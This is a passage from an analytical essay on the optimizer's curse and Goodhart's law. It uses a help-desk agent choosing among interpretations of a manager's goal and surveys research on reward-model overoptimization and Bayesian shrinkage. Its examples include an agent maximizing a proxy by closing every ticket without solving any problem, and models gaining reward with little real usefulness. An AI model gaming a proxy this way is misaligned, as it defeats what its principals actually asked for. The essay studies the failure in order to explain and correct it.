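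They support this with two simple models, described in Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. In both, simulated agents differ in skill, and most are near the average. In one model, the agents go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. Without this reinforcement, agents with more successes are more skilled on average. When it is strong, the agents with the most successes are less skilled on average than those who did somewhat less well. This happens because moderately skilled agents are common, and a few early successes can carry some of them to the top. There they outnumber the highly skilled agents, who are rare and succeed so often anyway that luck can add little to their record. The other model replaces reinforcement with random noise and gives similar results.

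In a later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, Denrell and Liu explain the inference behind the 2012 result. Reinforcement is stronger in some settings than in others, and the person judging does not know how strong it is. An extreme success suggests that reinforcement was strong, and therefore that success in this setting is weak evidence of quality. A simpler version of this inference applies to readings. The intended reading's score equals the true value of its plan ($A_c = T_c$), but a misreading's score may be unrelated to the value of its plan. An extreme score counts against a reading if it suggests that the reading belongs to the unreliable kind.

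The later paper also gives a case where the inference fails. If everyone already knows that reinforcement in an industry is strong, they learn nothing new about it from an extreme success. Similarly, if both kinds of reading have the same distribution of scores, a high score is no evidence of which kind a reading is.

Data on real careers partly fit the models. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, cite an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged no higher than about 40 to 45 with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next placing. This is a true reversal, although the next placing is only an indirect measure of talent.

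Earnings give a weaker result. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared Swedish men's earnings with their scores on military cognitive tests. As Oikofuge reports, the scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year and then levelled off, with a slight fall at the very top. Above that level, higher pay was hardly evidence for or against higher ability. The test also measures only one of the qualities that might earn a man his salary.

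*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) similarly concludes that a forecaster who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a big hit, may have poor judgement in general. All these results concern people and products, so they cannot show how scores are distributed among readings, but they do show that the pattern the charge depends on can arise from ordinary causes, without anyone arranging for the best performers to be bad.

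An agent should not simply take the second-highest score instead. In the complaints case, it would then choose R3 and take down the complaints form. The relation between success and quality can also have other shapes. In a later paper, Denrell and Liu found that among action and adventure films, average audience ratings rose with ticket sales, then fell, then rose again among the best sellers. They found no such dip among dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas. The shape depends on how the scores came about, so an agent needs to know the two distributions and can't rely on a fixed rule about ranks.

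### People usually ask for what can be done

There is also a good argument that a high score counts in a reading's favor. People seldom give instructions that they believe nobody can carry out, so a reading under which the agent can achieve almost nothing is probably not what they meant. Suppose the list had a fifth reading, on which the manager wanted every cause of complaint removed from the company's products by Friday. Its achievable value would be close to 0, and most people would reject it for that reason. On this view, $L(a)$ rises with the score, at least at the low end.

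In the complaints case, the result depends heavily on which consideration is stronger. Suppose misreadings tend to score high. Let their scores have density $2a$ between 0 and 1, so three-quarters of them lie above 0.5, and let the scores of intended readings be uniform over the same range. Then $L(a) = 1/(2a)$. Suppose instead that intended readings tend to score high because people ask for achievable things. Swapping the two densities gives $L(a) = 2a$.

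| Reading | Score | Plausibility | Probability if misreadings tend to score high | Probability if intended readings tend to score high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (intended) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| R2 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| R3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| R4 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

R2's probability falls from 0.15 to 0.08 under the first assumption, so the charge against it is correct, but rises to 0.23 under the second, so the charge is wrong. I invented these densities for illustration, but any agent that draws a conclusion from the scores has to assume some pair of densities, even if it never writes them down.

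Even the second assumption doesn't justify the rule. R2 starts out so much less plausible than R1 that its ratio would have to be about 3.7 times R1's to make it more probable, and it is only 2.5 times R1's. R4 is the most probable reading by a small margin, so an agent that reasoned carefully from achievability would send everyone an automatic reply. It would have done better to ignore the scores and choose R1, which was initially the most plausible reading.

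The argument from achievability is also stronger for low scores than for high ones, because it depends on what the goal-giver *believes* the agent can do. The manager was probably thinking of staff working through complaints, and may have thought it reasonable to hope they would solve half by Friday. If a single command could have finished the job, the manager would hardly have allowed until Friday. So a score far above what the goal-giver seems to expect can be a reason to doubt the reading, as can a score far below it.

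There is less reason for this doubt when the person who set the goal knows little about the work. People often take a problem to an expert who can solve it in a minute, and they are pleased to learn that it was easy. An agent that was suspicious of every easy task would misread many of those requests.

### What adding more candidates does

An agent can usually find more readings by looking longer, and the effect of adding them depends on the same two distributions. The following table gives the chance that the top-scoring reading is the intended one, for equally plausible readings with independent, normally distributed scores. All scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 unless the column heading gives a different value.

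| Number of readings | Same distribution | Misreadings have standard deviation 2 | Intended reading has mean 1 | Both differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 76% | 67% |
| 4 | 25% | 17% | 55% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.3% | 34% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.002% | 8% | 0.06% |

The rule becomes less accurate in every column as the list grows, but part of this is unavoidable because each reading also becomes less plausible. The column for identical distributions gives the accuracy of a random draw, so it is the baseline for the others. When misreadings are more spread out, the top score is no evidence either way with two readings. With a hundred, the rule is right about once in 50,000 times, compared with once in a hundred for a random draw. When the only difference is that intended readings score higher, the rule's accuracy relative to a random draw improves as the list grows. With a hundred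 readings, it is right about eight times as often as a random draw, but still wrong 92 percent of the time.

The last column is perhaps the most realistic, because it combines the tendency to ask for achievable things with the wider spread of misreadings. The rule does better than chance with four readings, about the same as chance with ten, and much worse with a hundred. The likelihood ratio here is highest at a score of about 1.3, so a moderately good score is the best sign that a reading is the intended one. Scores above about 2.8 count against a reading, and the top score on a long list is usually above that.

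James March found the same pattern in a 1991 model of competing firms, which Liu and Tsay summarize. Each firm's performance comes from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. As the number of competitors grows, a higher mean matters less, and eventually the top performer is likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. Similarly, achievability gives the intended reading an advantage that can decide the outcome on a short list but can become irrelevant as the list grows.

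That advantage can also disappear when both kinds of reading have the same spread, if extreme scores are common enough. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates firms, half of which are skilled. Skill adds one unit to performance, and luck adds a random amount that is fixed when the firm enters. In each period, new firms replace the worst-performing tenth. When luck follows a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. When luck follows a distribution with far more extreme values, the share rises at first and then falls back to nearly one half, so having passed a very demanding selection is no longer evidence of skill.

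In another version of the simulation, luck changes in every period, and the share of skilled firms rises under both distributions because firms that depend on luck eventually fail. The two versions correspond to the two gaps in a reading's score. A new, independent estimate of $A_i$ has a new estimation error, so a reading that ranked first only because of an earlier error will probably lose its place when the agent estimates again. The interpretation gap stays the same however often the agent repeats the calculation, so R2 would score 1.00 every time.

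The table also assumes that all the readings are equally plausible, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the rule loses by ignoring plausibility. Suppose one reading has a plausibility of 0.90, ninety-nine far-fetched ones share the remaining 0.10, and intended readings and misreadings have the same distribution of scores. The scores are then no evidence for or against any reading, and each of the hundred is equally likely to score highest. The rule therefore adopts the intended reading only 1 percent of the time, while an agent that ignored the scores and took the most plausible reading would be right 90 percent of the time.

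## Telling regression to the mean from a breakdown at the extremes

When the rule picks a misreading, the manager's loss, $A_c - T_i$, can be slight or nearly total, and research on Goodhart's law helps explain which. That research covers cases where people optimize a measure of a goal they care about and get less of the goal than they expected from the measure. Here, the goal is a plan's score under the intended reading, and the measure is its score under the misreading.

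### Goodhart's law and its kinds

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. In their basic model, someone cares about a goal $G$ but can only observe a measure $M$, and keeps the states of the world in which $M$ is above some threshold. Regressional Goodhart is the case

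$$M = G + \text{normal}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

This is the optimizer's curse again, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid it.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. One version is a change in regime:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a. \end{cases}$$

In one version of the breakdown, the true relation changes at the extremes, as when an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. In the other, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the measure relies on a simplification that is accurate only for ordinary cases, as when someone fits a straight line to the nearly straight part of a curve.

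*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier post on the same distinctions, gives a small example. The measure is a whole number from 0 to 1000, all equally likely, and the goal equals the measure except at 1000, where the goal is 0. The correlation between them is 0.994, but picking the highest measure gives the worst possible result.

The two remaining kinds are causal Goodhart, in which intervening on the measure breaks its causal link to the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent with different aims exploits the measure. The kinds often occur together. For example, the command that closes every ticket is extremal because nobody does this in an ordinary week, and causal because it sets the measure directly.

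### A near miss and a breakdown

Both kinds can make a misreading outscore the intended reading. Suppose there are 100 open complaints, and 25 of them have waited over a week. The manager cares twice as much about each of these as about a recent one, but the agent considers a near miss of R1 that counts every solved complaint equally. The staff have 225 hours before Friday. An old complaint takes nine hours to solve and a recent one takes five.

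Under the intended reading, the best plan is to solve the 25 old complaints, which earns 50 of a possible 125 points, or 0.40. Under the near miss, the best plan is to solve 45 recent ones, which scores 0.45, so the agent, following the rule, chooses the near miss. The true value of that plan is 45 points out of 125, or 0.36, so the agent overstates it by 0.09 and the manager loses 0.04.

This case resembles regressional Goodhart, although nothing in it is random. The two readings give most plans somewhat different scores, and choosing the highest-scoring plan under one reading favours plans which that reading scores higher than the other does. Solving more problems is still better under both readings, at the top of the range as much as elsewhere.

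R2, the reading that counts closed tickets, by contrast stops tracking R1 at the extremes. Staff normally close a ticket once they have solved the problem, so in ordinary weeks the scores under R1 and R2 rise together. But the staff can't solve even half of the problems by Friday, so any plan that closes more than half of the tickets must close some whose problems remain. The plan that closes all of them might solve none. We can't infer from the ordinary weeks that the two scores will agree on this plan, because none of those weeks contained a plan like it.

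### How the tail of the error decides

Independent random error is harmless in some cases and ruinous in others, depending on how often very large errors occur. Let $M = G + \xi$, where the error $\xi$ is independent of the goal. If the goal is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon$, then

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{1 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

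Under regression to the mean, a plan's true value is on average a fixed fraction of its score, so choosing from more plans always finds better ones on average. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the best-looking of ten plans is truly worth 1.09 on average, and the best-looking of a hundred is worth 1.77. In both cases the agent expects twice the true value.

A simpler example shows how the result depends on the error distribution. Half of all plans are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. To score $m$, a good plan needs an error of $m - 1$ and a bad plan needs an error of $m$. The odds that a plan with score $m$ is good are therefore $f(m-1)/f(m)$, where $f$ is the density of the error. The table compares three error distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. One is a power law, whose density falls with the fourth power of the error.

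| Score | Chance the plan is good: normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 88% | 94% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 88% | 71% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 88% | 59% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 88% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 3 is so much rarer than an error of 2 that a plan scoring 3 is almost certainly good. With power-law errors, an error of 101 is nearly as common as an error of 100, so a score of 101 gives almost no information about how good the plan is. With exponential errors, which are the boundary between these two cases, selecting harder beyond a certain point neither helps nor hurts.

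*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both outcomes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Suppose the agent picks at random among plans that score above a threshold, much as a quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction. If the error is independent of true value and its tail is light enough, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided true value has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than true value's, the average true value returns to what it would be without selection. The simulation of competing firms described earlier gave the same result when luck had extreme values.

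El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look instead at the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero as the cutoff rises, and strong if it becomes negative. With normal errors, the correlation goes to zero very slowly, and the decline does little damage. If the errors have half the standard deviation of the goal, the correlation is 0.89 overall and 0.53 within the top 1 percent. But the average true value in that top 1 percent is still 2.38 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for a perfect measure.

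The strong law appears when the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law with finite variance. As selection gets stricter, the average true value rises, then falls back to 0.5, the average without selection. If both goal and error follow power laws, the correlation among the top options approaches 1 when the goal has the heavier tail, but turns negative when the error does, though sometimes only under extreme selection. In one example with very small errors, the correlation turns negative only at around the top one in four million.

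El-Mhamdi and Hoang also use the bounded cases to advise against selecting fewer than the top 49 percent of candidates when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, or fewer than the top 14 percent when it is 0.99. These figures are too pessimistic, because the derivation uses a variance of 1 for a goal distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct variance is 1/12. With that variance and exponential errors, the correlation vanishes at about the top 14 percent in the first case and the top 4 percent in the second. The qualitative warning still holds, since a correlation of 0.9 seems high enough to justify selecting far fewer than the top 14 percent.

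If the error $\xi$ is independent of a plan's true value, the selected plans are on average at least as good as random ones, however heavy the error's tail. A plan with true value $g$ passes a threshold $t$ with probability $P(\xi \ge t - g)$, which never decreases as $g$ increases, so better plans are at least as likely to pass as worse ones. Even the strong law only makes hard selection worse than moderate selection. If an agent's selected plans are worse on average than random ones, the error must depend on the plan's true value.

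### Errors that get larger as plans get worse

We should expect that kind of dependence from misreadings. A plan's scores under R2 and R1 differ only slightly when staff close only solved tickets, but they differ greatly when staff close tickets without solving any, so the worst plans have the biggest errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting on a measure can make the average true value fall without limit. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower, so selection favours the options with the heaviest tails. Checking the error's average and variance at each value of the goal would not reveal the problem.

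They also simulate a recommender system in which the measure and the goal are the same formula except for one parameter. A program recommends items to a user over a hundred rounds and adjusts after each response, and the only choice is how large the adjustments should be. The measure sets the parameter to 50, which makes the user's taste hard to shift. The true value is 5, so the user's taste drifts toward whatever the program has shown before. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the goal correlate at 0.8. The setting with the highest measure scores 61,099 on the measure and 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scores 56,539 on the goal.

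The two functions are like two readings that agree about everything except one fact about the user, and choosing by the wrong one loses more than 98 percent of the achievable value. So the number of differences between two readings is a poor guide to the loss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as strong evidence about real systems, but it refutes the idea that a single wrong parameter can cause only a small loss.

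### What happens to whatever a reading leaves out

A reading that drops a requirement tends to score higher than the intended reading. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published a theorem about what happens to the dropped requirement. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* restates the theorem and criticizes the conclusion they drew from it.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all the features, while a proxy depends on only some of them. Increasing any feature takes resources, which are limited. The theorem is that if an optimization process settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest value. If one of those features were above its lowest value, reducing it slightly would free resources without affecting the proxy. Using those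 resources to increase a feature in the proxy would raise the proxy further, so the original state could not have been the maximum.

Neth's example has two features, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can go below 0. They must satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and true utility is $x + y$. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Maximizing $x$ alone gives $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, so utility is only about 4.25.

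Whether this is a disaster depends on the starting state. True utility falls by 1.75 from $(3, 3)$, which has a total of 6, but rises by 0.25 from $(2, 2)$, which has a total of 4. Neth distinguishes the ideal proxy loss, measured from the best achievable state, from the actual proxy loss, measured from the starting state. The ideal loss is the quantity $A_c - T_i$ from the argument about readings, and here it is 2.40 regardless of the starting state.

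Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted a stronger conclusion, that pursuing the proxy eventually does serious harm. They used a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of true utility, the states that reach that level within the cost limit would form a closed and bounded region if the features had no lower limits. Under this condition, for any proxy and any level of true utility, there is an omitted feature whose lower limit can be set low enough to guarantee that true utility ends up at or below that level.

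Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because the harm occurs only if the minimum is low enough. The example satisfies compactness, yet an agent that starts at $(2, 2)$ does some good, because $y$ can't fall below 0. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. The manager's utility presumably has one, since only so many customers can leave angry, but it would be odd if that made the proxy safe.

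Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every state that maximizes true utility, some omitted feature is above its minimum. The proxy's best state then can't maximize true utility, so the ideal loss is positive. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. For example, a university department that maximizes its number of publications can perhaps give up a little significance per paper and still gain, but if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers makes up for it.

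For R2, the omitted feature is the number of solved problems. Actual Balance might hold if staff would have solved some problems anyway and closing all the tickets would stop them by hiding who was waiting. But the theorem doesn't quite apply, because it assumes that more resources can always increase the proxy further, and R2 reaches its maximum of 1.00 with one command. Because of that ceiling, the agent then has most of the week left and no reason either to solve problems or to prevent staff from solving them.

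The model does not include uncertainty. Its results describe only the end of the process, so experiments are needed to find out how soon true utility begins to fall.

### Measurements on reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to see where this goes wrong would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores.

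They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers earn more reward. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the original model by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With the original model's gold score set to 0, these curves fitted the results:

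$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The first peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

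Gao and colleagues assign the two terms to different Goodhart effects. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so they read the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ as regressional Goodhart. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when the answers move away from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$, which they interpret as greater robustness.

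The attribution is an interpretation, since heavy-tailed independent error could also make the gold score fall after a peak. But independent error can't push the gold score of best-of-$n$ below that of a randomly chosen answer, and the fitted curve eventually falls below that level. If the formula holds that far, at least some of the error must depend on the quality of the answers.

The formulas also imply that the two effects need different remedies. Suppose developers collect new labels and train a new proxy $k$ times over the same total distance. If the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score under reinforcement learning increases by $\beta d \log k$. The new labels reduce the loss from the $\beta$ term but leave the $\alpha$ term unchanged.

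These were GPT-3 models, now several generations old, and Gao and colleagues thought them too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for systems capable of doing so. The experiment also treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so it leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want.

Developers often try to limit over-optimization with a penalty on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model earns a reward above $t$ with a tiny probability $q$. A modified model could raise that probability to $1/t$, which adds about 1 to its average reward. The KL divergence is then roughly

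$$\frac{1}{t} \log \frac{1/t}{q}.$$

If $q$ shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the divergence stays close to 1. If $q = t^{-3}$, it is about 0.09 at $t = 100$ and about 0.002 at $t = 10{,}000$. So with heavy tails, a model can gain arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the original, and without being any more useful. The theorem proves only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training would more likely produce a different model.

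Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards mostly looked close to normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. If a model produced the highest-reward input from that search 1 percent of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13, higher than that of best-of-60,000, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. This particular failure therefore looks unlikely for those two models. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The favourable theorems also require errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice.

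### Errors where data are thin

A model can also be accurate almost everywhere but fail on exactly the options an optimizer selects. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that these errors produce a winner's curse that the usual precautions don't remove.

In their simplest example, a decision-maker chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The outcome rises steadily to its maximum at a dose of, say, 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. The decision-maker fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited, noise-free data from doses spread evenly over the range. The line's typical error is only about 6 percent of the maximum outcome. But the line is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts 99.5 percent of the maximum and the true outcome is zero.

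When the errors are purely random, a second, independent data set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's value. Here it would give the same line and the same overestimate. Bastani and colleagues prove that something similar can happen even when the model can represent the true relation. Statistical methods often pull uncertain coefficients toward zero to prevent overfitting, and this can leave errors that recur in new data sets wherever data are sparse.

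They tested the problem on a realistic case, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They simulated refugees and 43 locations, modelled on published American data, so that no assignment could improve the expected employment rate. Following the standard method, they trained a predictive model on 33,000 past cases, used it to choose assignments for 1,000 new refugees, and used the same model to estimate the benefit. The estimated gains were around 60 percent, although the true gain was zero. Published studies had claimed gains of 22 to 75 percent. The simulation shows that the method would produce large estimates even if there were no real gains. It doesn't show that the published claims are false, and one of the research teams has since produced estimates that don't rely on a predictive model.

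This is extremal Goodhart with a known goal, and it can affect the help desk even if the agent adopts R1, the right reading. Suppose the agent can't observe whether customers' problems are solved, so it learns to predict this from closed tickets in past weeks. Its predictions may be excellent for every week in the records. But if it then searches for the plan with the highest predicted number of solved problems, it will still find the command that closes every ticket, because the model's predictions fail for that plan too.

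### Signs of each kind

The most informative evidence is a few independent judgements of true value at several levels of selection. If true value keeps rising with the score, and falls short of it by about the fraction expected from ordinary plans, the problem is probably regression to the mean. If true value levels off or falls, either the errors have heavy tails or the relation between score and true value has changed. If it falls below the value of a random plan, independent error can't explain it.

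The two problems also call for different data. More records of ordinary weeks reduce random errors in the agent's estimates, but do little to correct a model that is wrong only for unusual plans. Correcting that model requires data on the kinds of plans the optimizer has reached, as when Gao and colleagues consider training a new proxy on fresh labels.

Some signs of a breakdown are visible before anyone has judged a result. If a plan scores far above every plan in the records, past agreement between the measure and the goal is weak evidence about it. A large lead over the runner-up is another warning. Among a hundred normally distributed scores, the highest exceeds the second by only about a third of a standard deviation on average, whereas with heavy tails it is often far ahead. What the plan eliminates can be a sign too. The near miss produces roughly an ordinary week's work in a different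 order, but the best plans under R2, R3 and R4 have no precedent in the records, and none requires anyone to solve a customer's problem.

A real discovery can show the same signs as a breakdown. If one billing fault had caused most of the complaints, repairing it would also be unlike anything in the records and would score far above the alternatives. The agent can use these signs to choose which plans to check, but if it rejected every plan that shows them, it would lose some of the best ones.

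## Shrinking the scores toward a prior

An agent that expects its highest score to be too high can lower its scores before it chooses. Smith and Winkler proposed a four-step procedure for doing this with Bayes' rule.

1. Before looking at the estimates, describe how the true values of such options usually vary. This description is the prior.
2. Describe how far each estimate is likely to be from the true value. This is the error model.
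3. For each option, use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the estimate, and take the average of the resulting distribution, the posterior mean.
4. Choose the option with the highest posterior mean.

Suppose the true values are normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $V$ is normal around the true value $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The density of $\mu$ given $V$ is then proportional to

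$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu - m)^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{(V - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is another normal distribution, so its mean lies at its peak, where $(V - \mu)/\sigma^2 = (\mu - m)/\tau^2$. Solving for $\mu$ gives the posterior mean:

$$\hat\mu = m + B(V - m), \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves the estimate toward the prior mean. $B$ is the fraction of the distance from $m$ that remains. $B$ is close to 1 when the error is small compared with the spread of true values and close to 0 when the error is much larger.

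*SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving the prompts given to AI models, applies this formula to its own results. The method repeatedly keeps the prompt with the highest measured score, and the gains measured along the way add up to 29.4 percent, a figure *SAGE* calls optimistically biased. The measurement noise was larger than the estimated spread of true gains, so $B$ is below one half and the formula moves a typical measured gain more than halfway to the average.

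### Why the expected disappointment is zero

The original estimates were unbiased, meaning they were right on average for any fixed true value. But when the agent chooses, it knows the estimates and not the true values, so it needs a number that is right on average given those estimates. The posterior mean is such a number by definition.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) turns this into a short proof. Let $V$ now stand for the whole list of estimates, and let $k$ be the option with the highest posterior mean. Once $V$ is fixed, so is $k$. The average true value of option $k$ given $V$ is therefore $\hat\mu_k$, and

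$$E[\hat\mu_k - \mu_k] = E\big[\hat\mu_k - E[\mu_k \mid V]\big] = 0.$$

The proof does not depend on normal distributions. It also shows that no other rule based on the same estimates does better on average. If another rule picks option $j$, the expected true value given $V$ is $\hat\mu_j$, which can't exceed $\hat\mu_k$.

In the earlier case of ten plans with $m = 0$ and $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the plan with the highest estimate had an average true value of 1.09. The estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest of them averages $1.54 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.18$. Because $B$ is one half, shrinkage lowers the agent's expectation to 1.09 on average, which equals the average true value.

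A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates, which should have the same problem. They don't if the prior and the error model are right, because the new estimates already account for everything the agent will know when it chooses. If the prior or the error model is wrong, some of the problem can remain. An agent that thought $\tau$ was 2 in the example would keep 80 percent of each estimate and expect 1.74 from its choice, but would still get 1.09. If it thought $\tau$ was 0.5, it would expect only 0.44 and again get 1.09.

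*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises a related puzzle. With a very wide prior, $B$ is almost 1, so the posterior means are almost the same as the raw estimates, yet only the posterior means are supposed to be free of the curse. They are guaranteed to be free of it only if the true values really are as widely spread as the prior, in which case errors seldom determine which option ranks first. People who are unsure about a subject tend to choose priors wider than the actual spread of true values, so in practice part of the curse usually remains.

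The guarantee also holds only on average over many decisions. If the ten options in one decision were all worth exactly 0, the top estimate would average 1.54 and its shrunken value would average 0.77, which is still too high.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all the options have the same $m$ and $B$, the formula increases with the estimate, so the options stay in the same order. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments where each treatment's outcomes had the same variance. It recommends using the uncorrected estimates to pick a treatment. Corrections helped predict the winner's performance, but which one worked best depended on how much the treatments differed. When they differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate was also the best predictor.

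Shrinking can change the order of the options when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the true values have $m = 3$ and $\tau = 2$. One option has an estimate of 5 with an error of 1, and another has an estimate of 9 with an error of 4.

| Estimate $V$ | Error $\sigma$ | $B$ | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

The lower estimate now wins. The noisy one would have had to be above 11 to beat it.

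Shrinkage also helps in the earlier example, where an agent picked a bad action about 90 percent of the time because the errors in its estimates had a standard deviation of 100 for bad actions and 2 for good ones. Suppose all the agent knows about the true values of the ten actions is that they have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. It then moves every estimate toward −5, keeping 98 percent of the original distance for the good actions but only 2 percent for the bad ones. A bad action would need an estimate of over 750 to win, which would take an error of more than seven standard deviations. The agent still overrates the bad actions, since an estimate of 100 shrinks to about −3 and their true value is −20, but it almost never chooses one.

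Different priors can also change the order. Suppose two options have estimates of 5 and 6, and shrinking halves each estimate's distance from its prior mean. If the first option belongs to a group that averages 5 and the second to one that averages 2, their posterior means are 5 and 4.

These results depend on the distributions being normal. With the power-law errors of the earlier table, a plan scoring 3 was less likely to be good than one scoring 2, so the right correction reverses their order even though both have the same prior and the same kind of error. The posterior mean also need not lie between the prior mean and the estimate, and *Updating Toward the Signal* gives conditions under which it does. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3. An estimate of 0.7 is then much more likely to have come from a plan worth 1,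 so the correct adjustment raises the estimate to the posterior mean of 0.90.

### What the formula needs when the options are readings

For readings, $V_i$ is the reading's score $A_i$, which estimates $T_i$, the true worth of the reading's best plan. The prior describes how much such plans have been worth to the people who gave the instructions. The error is the interpretation gap, $A_i - T_i$. Recalculating $A_i$ leaves this gap unchanged, so the agent needs past instructions for which someone later established what the goal-giver meant. It can then compare the candidate readings' scores with the true worth of their plans.

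With enough of these cases, the agent could plot true worth against score and fit a line. In the normal model, the slope of that line is $B$. If scores of a certain kind are too high on average, the fitted line also corrects for that. A flat line means that such scores carry no information about true worth. The formula doesn't allow a downward slope, since $B$ can't be negative.

In an invented example based on the complaints case, plans that were best under some reading have had an average true worth of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes the agent has found no average overstatement to subtract. In one version, every reading's score has an error of 0.30. In the other, the records show that readings about the customers' situation, such as R1, have errors of 0.10, while readings about tickets, forms and messages have errors of 0.60.

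| Reading | Score | Posterior mean, equal errors | Posterior mean, unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (intended) | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| R2 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| R3 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| R4 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

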